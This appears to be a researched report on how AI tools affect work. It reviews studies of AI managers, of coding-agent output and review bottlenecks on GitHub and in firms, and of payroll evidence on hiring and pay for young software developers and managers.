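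Workers may accept lower ratings and pay from an AI manager that they would resent from a person. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 workers did repeated tasks under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut pay by 40%, but workers' motivation and sense of fairness didn't fall. They reacted less emotionally to a rating from AI than to one from a person. Dong and colleagues warn that employers could use this to exploit staff quietly, since workers' anger normally limits what a manager can do to them. This acceptance makes it easier for a firm to automate supervision, but it isn't evidence that AI supervises well.

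Accounts from workplaces are less favourable to AI managers. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers whose tasks were assigned by AI said that following its output had become the default and that departing from it put them at a disadvantage. They also had fewer chances to ask questions, negotiate exceptions or learn from a manager. This evidence doesn't come from a trial, but it describes a loss that the pay experiment would have missed, because its workers did simple, repeated tasks and had little to negotiate.

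AI can reduce effort and trust even when it isn't used to manage people. In an experiment described by Smith (2026), 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands helped write a public health slogan. Participants put in 13% less voluntary effort when the researchers credited the example slogans to AI instead of a marketing professional, though they found the task about as meaningful. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, reports experiments in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee hadn't used AI and 24% if the employee had. Managers who distrust reports because they were written with AI will probably spend more time checking them, and may do so even when the work is good.

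None of these studies involves customers, who might react differently if AI refused them a refund or a loan.

Wikipedia's volunteers have worked since 2010 with ClueBot, a program that automatically removes vandalism. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes a study of the debates over its approval. At the time, the bot caught about 70% of the edits that people identified as vandalism, but it could also overrule honest contributors, who objected. The developers refined its rules, limited its authority and gave contributors a formal way to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell. Volunteers took on the work of hearing those complaints and deciding what the bot was allowed to do, so automating some supervision created new supervisory work for people.

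## Production records: from more code to released software

In a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by an estimated 180%, but the number of published releases by only about 30%. This is probably because people still have to review, combine and test the code, and AI has sped up those steps less. Production records like these cover far more people than the randomised trials and include the coding agents of 2025. But the tools were not assigned at random, and the records contain only rough measures of software quality.

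### From a line of code to a release

Developers save their work as commits, which bundle related changes under a short description. When a piece of work is ready, the developer submits its commits as a pull request. In a code review, colleagues read the changes, ask for any corrections and approve them. The developer then merges the changes into the project's main code. The team periodically packages the project as a release, a numbered version for people to use.

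Suppose a team adds a payment page to a shopping app. It might write 2,000 lines of code, save them in 25 commits, submit four pull requests and publish one release. Each step leaves a dated record, so researchers can see how much of a gain in coding speed carries through to releases.

### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on the use of GitHub Copilot. They compared three generations of tools:

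- **Autocomplete** suggests code as the developer types, as Copilot did in 2022.
- **Interactive agents**, such as Claude Code, edit files while the developer watches and approves.
- **Autonomous agents**, such as OpenAI's Codex, take a described task and come back with a pull request.

Their method, a matched event study, is a difference-in-differences comparison built around the date when each person starts using a tool:

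1. They dated each developer's adoption from subscription data or from traces in public code, such as a pull request created by an agent.
2. They matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active exactly one year earlier. By 2025, many people who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately, so developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison group.
3. They measured each person's weekly output relative to that person's own average in the 11 weeks before adoption.
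4. They compared the two groups 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

The table shows the estimated increase at each stage, in per cent. The last row adds up the rows above it.

| | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228 | 36 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Interactive agents | 741 | 109 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
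| Autonomous agents | 658 | 34 | 72 | 14 | not estimated |
| All three | about 1,630 | about 180 | about 150 | about 50 | about 30 |

Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% when autonomous agents are added too. The 180% adds together effects on different people, some who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others who adopted agents in 2025. Demirer and colleagues give no release figure for autonomous agents because these agents can't publish releases.

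The averages also give every developer equal weight, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who made about 21 a week. The 62% is probably a better guide to the effect on full-time professionals. Releases rose by 29% for Claude Code users but hardly changed for users of Copilot's agent and Codex, perhaps because different kinds of developers chose each tool.

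Selection is the biggest threat to these estimates, because people often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy period. To gauge this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, but showed no lasting rise after they subscribed to GitHub Pro. Some of the AI effect may therefore be selection, but probably not most of it. Because the comparison is with the previous year, the estimates would also include anything else that made developers' output grow faster in 2025 than in 2024.

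Comparing users directly with non-users would be a much worse way to measure AI's effect. *Agentic Code Review*, a blog post, cites data from the code analysis firm GitClear in which people who use AI daily produce about four times as much as non-users but only about 12% more than they did a year earlier. Most of the daily users may already have been prolific, which is a simpler explanation than the post's reading of four times the code for a tenth more value.

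### New apps and their users

A release may still be useless, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in four software marketplaces. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New browser extensions in Google's Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, and the number of new apps in Google's Android store recovered modestly after years of decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

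Total use of new apps didn't rise. The total downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat in the two phone stores and fell in the Chrome store. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, since attention doesn't grow with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also leave out software that companies build for their own use. This software has no app store ratings, but professional developers' extra work may go into it.

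### Finished work in 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of about 300 million work events from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. They cover code, calendars and Jira, a program teams use to list work to be done. In Jira, an "issue" is one item of work, such as a bug to fix, and an "epic" is a whole project or feature.

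Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design based on when each firm adopted AI tools. They argue that differences in how long firms take over security checks, legal approval and pilot schemes have little to do with how fast the firms are growing.

| Change after a firm adopts | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
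| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed issues and epics | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

With agents, finished work may have risen, but the data rule out a gain of more than 12%, which is smaller than the gain in code. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Chen and Stratton interpret this as a bottleneck in code review. They found no significant change in employment that they could attribute to AI.

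Counting completed Jira issues avoids some of the problems with counting releases. A team that publishes every two weeks will make the same number of releases even if each one contains twice as many features, but it should complete more issues. Teams could have started writing bigger issues, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no change in the average predicted time. That check depends on how well the issue descriptions reflect the work.

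The flat counts have other possible explanations. Managers usually decide how much work to plan, so finished work may not rise if they don't plan more. Jellyfish suggests that firms may be using AI on low-risk work, such as old bugs, and spending the saved time on testing and repairs that don't show up as new features. The 718 firms all bought a product for measuring their engineers, so they may not be typical. The estimates also average over everyone in a firm that adopted AI, including people who never used it, which is one reason they are much smaller than the GitHub estimates.

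### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used records from 802 developers there to study how review changed as pull requests multiplied. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

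Only part of this increase came from the developers' own use of AI. He and colleagues compared AI users with coworkers in the same month and estimated that using AI led to about 1.5 times as many pull requests. The rest of the increase came for everyone at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell how much of it came from better models. They found no extra gain for AI users after any new model came out, while Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect rose sharply after a new Claude model in late 2025. The company's data are weak evidence on this point because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last model He and colleagues examined.

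The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach a numerical target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was much larger in newer projects (44%) than in those begun before 2022 (12%, not significant), which fits METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers on mature code.

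Total pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing code grew by only half. The company mostly closed the gap by having AI do more of the review.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

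The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, even though they went through no more rounds of revision than others of similar size.

The company counts merged pull requests, not features or sales, so He and colleagues can't show whether customers got a better product. The company was also a favourable case, with enthusiastic managers and no limit on spending on AI tools. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

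### Costs that appear later

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, looked for damage that takes longer to appear in open-source projects. They compared projects that began accepting pull requests from coding agents with similar projects that didn't. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI use, commits rose by 36% and lines of code by 77%. In 117 projects whose developers already used AI inside their code editors, neither changed significantly, so the gains from successive tools may not add up in the way Demirer and colleagues assumed when calculating their totals.

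Quality seemed to get worse in both groups. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely mistakes rose by about 18%, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by about 39%. In the projects that already used AI editors, complexity was higher than expected two months before the agents arrived, so agents may not have caused all of the increase. Complexity is also an indirect sign of quality, and in the *Echoes of AI* experiment, other developers had no consistent trouble extending code written with AI.

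The rate of undone changes stayed flat at the company He and colleagues studied, but that doesn't settle the question, because complicated code may cause problems only when someone has to change it. Catalini and colleagues' "Runaway Risk Zone" describes the same danger of delayed losses.

### The bottleneck model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. AI can do part of a stage, but its work is useful only after review. If a developer can review three pull requests an hour and spends two hours a day on review, an agent that submits 50 a day adds no more usable work than one that submits six. This limit disappears only if AI's work needs no review.

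For one stage, the formula is:

Y = (θX^ρ + (1 − θ)H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is a stage's output, X is the AI-assisted output from the stage before, H is human effort, and θ is the weight on X. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is zero, the stage needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, just as each car needs one steering wheel. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25. At that value, if human effort became twice as expensive relative to AI-assisted output, a firm would use only about 19% more AI-assisted output per hour of human effort.

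With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If the two inputs have equal weights, the formula becomes Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3). The table starts with both inputs at 1.

| X (AI-assisted output) | H (human effort) | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The first doubling therefore provides about four-fifths of the possible gain, and further progress depends on H.

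Software goes through several such stages, and the gain shrinks at each one. Demirer and colleagues chose θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 as the values that best fit the autocomplete results. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases, turns the 228% rise in lines into a 9% rise in releases, compared with an observed rise of 10%. By the same calculation, even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9%.

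Releases rose more with interactive agents, by 20%. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. The bottleneck could therefore ease as AI takes on more review and testing.

The model's good fit to the autocomplete data is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has two adjustable values and only five results to match. It also assumes that every stage works the same way. Because it holds human effort fixed, it leaves out the possibility that developers spend the hours AI saves them on review. Amdahl's law allows larger gains because it assumes that they do. In the example above, if people doubled their review effort and had unlimited code, output would rise by 152% instead of 26%.

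### Doing the remaining tasks better

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It describes work in which failure at one task can ruin the whole product. Imas gives the example of a programmer whose code only partly works. In the theory, the quality of a product is the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together.

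Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add AI to this theory. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Suppose a developer spends ten hours a week each on planning, coding, reviewing and talking to users, and does each task at a quality of 0.8. The product's quality is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. If AI does the coding equally well, the developer has over 13 hours for each remaining task. If that raises their quality to 0.9, the product's quality rises to 0.8 × 0.9³, or 0.58.

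In this example, the firm gains even if AI codes somewhat worse than the developer did. At an AI quality of 0.6, the product scores 0.44, which is better than before, but at 0.5 it scores 0.36, which is worse. Whether automating a task benefits the firm therefore depends on how the worker uses the freed time as well as on how good the AI is.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that pay can rise when AI automates part of a job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They also argue that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other, because the scores simply add the tasks up. This is a good reason not to treat the developers' score of 0.87 as the share of their jobs at risk. But the argument also applies to managers, whose score of 0.47 adds up interdependent tasks too, so it doesn't show which job is safer. It also assumes that some essential tasks remain for people,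 which could stop being true as AI improves.

The production records show little sign that developers have moved their time in this way. At the company that set out to double its output, people commented on a smaller share of pull requests, and the median reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments each month as before. Developers seem to have spent most of the saved time producing more code. A public target for pull requests would encourage that, so developers at firms with different targets might behave more as the theory predicts.

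### How developers' work changes

Faster coding could free developers for planning and coordination, or lead them to write even more code. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) found the second result among open-source maintainers. GitHub gave its top maintainers free access to Copilot, and the study compared those just above and just below the cut-off, who should otherwise be very similar. Maintainers with access did more coding and less project management. They also worked more on their own and tried more new things, and the change was larger for people of lower ability.

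This design reduces selection bias much more than comparing people who chose a tool with people who didn't, though its results apply only to maintainers near the cut-off. These maintainers could also choose their work more freely than employees whose managers assign it, and open-source developers often spend more time on project management than they would like, according to MIT IDE's *Beyond productivity: GenAI and the changing nature of work*. Two of the five researchers worked for Microsoft and GitHub.

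Records from firms show a much smaller shift in the same direction. For *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton sorted about 17 million Jira issues by whether they were mainly coding that needed little knowledge of the company. These issues made up 54% of an engineer's monthly work before AI, and adopting AI raised the share by one percentage point. The other issues more often required planning, decisions under ambiguity or working with colleagues, and engineers didn't do more of them. This is evidence against the idea that assistants shift developers from coding to strategy, but the study covers only Copilot and Cursor, not autonomous agents.

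Assistants did change what coding involves. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which developers using Copilot spent 22% of their time evaluating its suggestions and 14% writing new code. Agents probably shift more time from writing to evaluating. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, quotes Josh King, chief technology officer of the AI firm &above, who says its projects have gone from three or four open pull requests at a time to more than 20. He says review is about half of a developer's job. This is only one executive's estimate, but the load per reviewer also doubled at He and colleagues' company.

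Some of the new work is fixing what other people's AI produced. Scientific American reports that engineers sometimes have to help colleagues finish vibe-coded software, which is made by prompting an AI and accepting its code without much checking. Some open-source projects also receive more low-quality AI-written submissions, which take up their main developers' time. This work can grow without any increase in features, so it may help explain why finished work has risen so little.

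### Whether the remaining work is management

Directing an agent is much like managing a person. On GitHub, a developer can assign an issue to Copilot's agent as they would to a colleague, then wait for the result, ask for changes and approve it. Like a manager, someone with several agents has to decide which work matters most, describe it clearly, and choose which results to check closely.

But much of management is missing from this list. Agents don't need hiring, motivating or help with a difficult colleague, and a developer who directs them doesn't usually set a budget. Reviewing a pull request requires reading code, so it draws more on a developer's training than a manager's. The closest existing role in software is the lead developer, who already spends much of the week on design, review and supervision.

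Managers' work also seems to be becoming more like engineers' work. Among the 42 managers at the company in He and colleagues' study, pull requests rose by about 86% after they started using AI, a larger increase than for any group of engineers. Many of these managers had probably written little code before, so the increase may amount to few pull requests. It is still consistent with Anthropic's survey, in which managers were common among Claude users but management tasks were rare in their conversations.

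If this continues, job titles will be a worse guide to what people do, and comparisons based on O*NET's fixed task lists will become less accurate. A developer who hands most coding to agents would mainly specify, judge and approve work. Those remaining tasks might then have an exposure closer to a manager's, even though AI had already taken over much of the old job.

This remaining work isn't necessarily safe from automation. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI took over much of the checking within months, and late in the period the company began approving some pull requests automatically. Managers also check expense claims, progress reports and drafts, and a company might likewise automate that work because there is too much of it. Tests catch some of the coding mistakes that reviewers miss, but a misleading progress report may not cause trouble until the project is late.

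The bottleneck model should also apply to managers. If AI lets a manager write proposals three times as fast, senior colleagues can still read and approve only so many. Researchers can't yet measure this as they have for software, because management has no equivalent of commits, pull requests and releases. A company could count its managers' proposals, but it would have no record of which ones led to better decisions.

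## Jobs, hiring and pay in software and in management

American payroll records are some evidence that, among the youngest workers, developers lose more jobs to AI than managers do. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while the number of marketing and sales managers of the same age fell by less. But employment of older developers grew, and economists disagree about how much of the young developers' losses AI caused. There is much less evidence on managers, and most of it comes from company announcements.

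### How faster work can add jobs

A firm that saves labour with AI doesn't necessarily need fewer people, because it can charge less and sell more. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise for each 1% fall in price. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for a piece of software by 20%, and the firm cuts its price by 20%:

- If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by 10%, and the firm needs 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many developers, a fall of 12%.
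- If the elasticity is 2, sales rise by 40%, and the firm needs 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12 times as many developers, a rise of 12%.

It is unclear which case better describes software. Many companies have long lists of programs they want but can't afford, but Demirer and colleagues found that the recent surge in new phone apps hadn't raised the total use of new apps.

Demand works differently for managers because customers don't buy management separately. If AI lets each manager supervise 25% more people, a company needs 20% fewer managers for the same number of staff. It will keep them all only if it hires more staff or decides that closer supervision is worth the cost. The same time saving could therefore eliminate more jobs in management than in software.

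The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) track employment by exposure, but the lab acknowledges that its exposure measures leave out how demand responds to lower prices. Earlier counts of vulnerable jobs have a poor record. Anthropic cites a prominent study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, most of which still had healthy growth a decade later. Massenkoff and McCrory compared exposure with the US government's job projections for 2024 to 2034 and found a slight relationship. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. The theoretical β scores had no correlation with the projections.

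Pay can move in the opposite direction from employment. The effect depends on whether the technology removes a job's simple tasks or its expert ones, as with Autor and Thompson's two kinds of clerk. If AI takes over only the simple parts of programming, firms will employ fewer developers at higher pay, mostly for design and review. If it takes over the expert parts, people without a computing degree will build software with agents, and pay will fall. The same goes for managers. AI that prepares schedules would leave a job that fewer people can do, while AI that reliably predicts which products will sell would open the job to people with less experience.

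### Young workers in the payroll records

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used these records to follow several million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by their 2023 β scores and compared employment trends by age since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6%, while employment of older workers had risen by 6% to 9%.

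Firms that hire many young graduates may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed and less exposed workers of the same age within the same firm and month. A firm that cut its young developers by 20% and its young warehouse staff by 5% would therefore affect the estimate, but a firm that cut all its young staff by 10% would not.

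With this adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 16% relative to those in the least exposed jobs. Estimates for other age groups were much smaller and not statistically significant. The 16% may be slightly too high, because the paper's text gives the estimate as 15 log points, or about 14%.

The August 2025 version of the paper, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, gives separate results for developers and two kinds of manager or supervisor.

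| Occupation | Exposure group (5 is highest) | Employment at ages 22 to 25, October 2022 to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 5 | Down nearly 20% |
| Marketing and sales managers | 4 | Down, by less than developers |
| First-line production supervisors | 3 | Up, by less than for workers over 35 |

The order matches the exposure ranking, but two occupations are weak evidence about management. Few people run a team at 23, and a young marketing manager may manage campaigns instead of staff. Production supervisors work on the factory floor. Neither group resembles the middle managers and executives people usually mean when they say that judgement protects management.

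In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also listed management among the jobs where people mostly use Claude to augment their work and employment rose, and software among the jobs where people mostly use it to automate work and employment fell. This is the most direct support in the payroll data for the jobs claim, but the classification relies on records of Claude conversations, few of which are about management tasks.

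The gap has since grown, according to an August 2026 update by the same researchers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened*. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Unlike the earlier 16%, these figures aren't adjusted for firms, so they aren't directly comparable with it.

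Across all ages, employment growth differs modestly between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment since November 2022 has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 2.0% in the least exposed fifth. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample. The July 2026 edition of the lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows large falls in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25, modest falls in the next age groups, and growth among older developers.

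Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the young workers' losses mostly to reduced hiring. Slower hiring can shrink a young workforce quickly without any layoffs. Suppose a company has 100 developers, 16 of them aged 22 to 25, and hires four 22-year-olds a year as four developers turn 26. If it starts hiring three a year instead, after four years it will have 12 developers in that age group. That is a quarter fewer, while its total will have fallen by only 4%.

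### Other causes of the downturn

Frank and colleagues argue that job prospects in exposed occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT. They used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate each occupational group's risk of unemployment. People in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than others. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster.

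Interest rates are one likely cause. In March 2022, the US central bank began its steepest series of rate rises in four decades. In Frank and colleagues' statistical model, the gap between exposed and other occupations narrowed as rates rose. Once the model accounts for interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more. When interest rates are left out, the same data appear to show a large effect of AI.

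Software had other problems at the time. Job postings for developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply, probably because firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. From the 2022 tax year, American firms also had to spread the tax deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once. Frank and colleagues offer the tax change only as a hypothesis, because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment.

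Unemployment claims miss graduates who never got a first job, so Frank and colleagues also studied LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in jobs highly exposed to AI, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT. Recent classes were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a weak market for graduates rather than a problem specific to AI.

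In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues dispute the role of interest rates. They point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers has also kept widening since rates peaked. But they concede that, with the adjustment for firms, the fall becomes significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes.

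The paper's August 2026 update adds more reasons for caution. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, some of the differences in trend began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Improved data processing also made the estimates that adjust for firms more sensitive to technical choices. That weakens the 16% figure, which was the original paper's best evidence that the gap reflected more than how well firms were doing overall.

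Frank and colleagues make a strong case that AI didn't start the downturn, which began before most people had used a chatbot. Their case is weaker for 2025 and 2026, when coding agents spread, because their unemployment records end in October 2025. Unemployment risk in computing jobs also rose in California and Washington, two centres of the software industry, after ChatGPT's release. Most likely, higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom hurt young developers first. AI has probably added to their difficulties since 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

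### Hiring at firms that use AI

A better test than the date of ChatGPT's release is whether hiring fell more at firms that adopted AI. Research summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab points in different directions:

- In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed.
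- In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.
- Lambert and Schindler found a fall in the junior share of hiring in exposed jobs, but exposure to remote work could explain it.

The Danish result counts against AI as the cause, because firms whose employees use AI at work should be the ones that need fewer juniors. Frank and colleagues point out a weakness in the American result, which identifies adopters by whether they advertised dedicated generative AI jobs. Such firms may have been changing their workforce in other ways.

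Chen and Stratton have better information on adoption, because they know when each of their 718 firms started using coding tools. They found almost no effect of coding agents on total employment and can rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers is also close to zero but much less precise, ruling out only falls of more than 13.8%. Their data also stop in March 2026, and firms may take longer than that to change how many people they employ.

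In *Labor market impacts*, Massenkoff and McCrory used a monthly government survey and found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. However, workers aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, a fall not found among workers over 25. The 14% fall is barely statistically significant. The young workers who didn't start these jobs may also have stayed in their old ones, taken different jobs or gone back to study.

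Hiring can be low while unemployment stays stable because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a developer doesn't count as an unemployed developer.

In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found a similar pattern in government employment records. Industries more exposed to AI employed and hired fewer early-career workers, and this held in most sectors. Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is suspiciously fast for a tool that few firms had adopted, and some of the changes in trend date back to the start of the pandemic. The records group workers by industry, not occupation, so they can't separate a bank's young developers from its young managers.

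### Pay has changed less than hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in salary trends between more and less exposed jobs at any age. In Autor and Thompson's terms, AI may have removed both simple and expert tasks, with effects on pay that cancel out. Employers may also be slow to change salaries, so the first effects appear in hiring. The payroll data cover only base pay, so they would not show a cut to the bonuses or company shares that many developers receive.

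Frank and colleagues found a larger change for graduates. Before December 2022, people whose first job was highly exposed to AI earned more than otherwise similar graduates, and this advantage then shrank by roughly 70%. But graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed skills, such as writing and coding, found jobs faster after ChatGPT's release and earned slightly more, which is evidence against the view that AI has made those skills worthless. The salaries are a model's estimates based on details such as job title and employer, and Frank and colleagues couldn't check them against actual pay.

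*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, reaches a different conclusion about who loses. It estimates a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations with heavy recorded use of Claude, and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers. Top earners, who include many developers and managers, had no significant loss. The estimate is also a difference-in-differences comparison, so it depends on the assumption that pay in the heavy-use occupations and the comparison group would otherwise have grown alike.

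None of these studies finds a clear fall in pay for experienced developers or for managers. They also don't find the rise in pay that the theory predicts for people whose simple tasks disappear. It may be too early for either effect to show up.

### The shortfall in white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. It has about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on that path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

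The researchers found that companies were holding back on hiring rather than laying people off. In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. This difference is better evidence of an AI effect than the 1.5 million figure, which depends on the assumption that office jobs would have kept growing at their pre-pandemic pace.

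The researchers name interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The total combines developers, managers and every other kind of office worker, so it doesn't help compare software engineering with management.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor describe much knowledge work as a sandwich of three layers: deciding, executing and delivering. For a payment page, these would be agreeing what the page should do, writing the code, and getting the page tested and into use. They argue that AI shrinks the execution layer, but that more capable AI won't be enough by itself to automate the other two. Since software has very few regulatory barriers, they expect most other professions to be even better protected.

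To support this, they examined companies that announced layoffs in 2026 and found other explanations each time:

- Block, a financial technology company, cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder Jack Dorsey credited AI. The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure.
- Snap, which makes Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April, and its chief executive also cited AI. An activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and 150 of the jobs were in various roles in one division, which is not what one would expect if AI were replacing programmers across the company.
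- Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, cut about 3,000 jobs in May. The press linked the cuts to AI, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

New York State now asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs to declare whether AI played a part. None of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first year said it had. By late May 2026, only the coffee firm Nespresso had said so, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 workers laid off.

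These cases are good evidence that executives' explanations of layoffs are unreliable. The New York figures are less convincing than they look, because a company may be willing to mention AI to investors but reluctant to tell a government that it cut jobs because of AI. The filings also can't include people who were never hired. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point. They argue that AI affects jobs through slower hiring rather than layoffs, because a firm that dismisses experienced staff loses the knowledge it needs to use AI well.

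Firms can also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made smaller ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. Developers cut in anticipation of AI still lose their jobs, but this isn't displacement in the strict sense, since AI isn't doing their work. Firms may have to hire again if AI falls short of their expectations.

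Other evidence suggests that expectations matter less than this. In a randomised experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate but didn't change their hiring plans.

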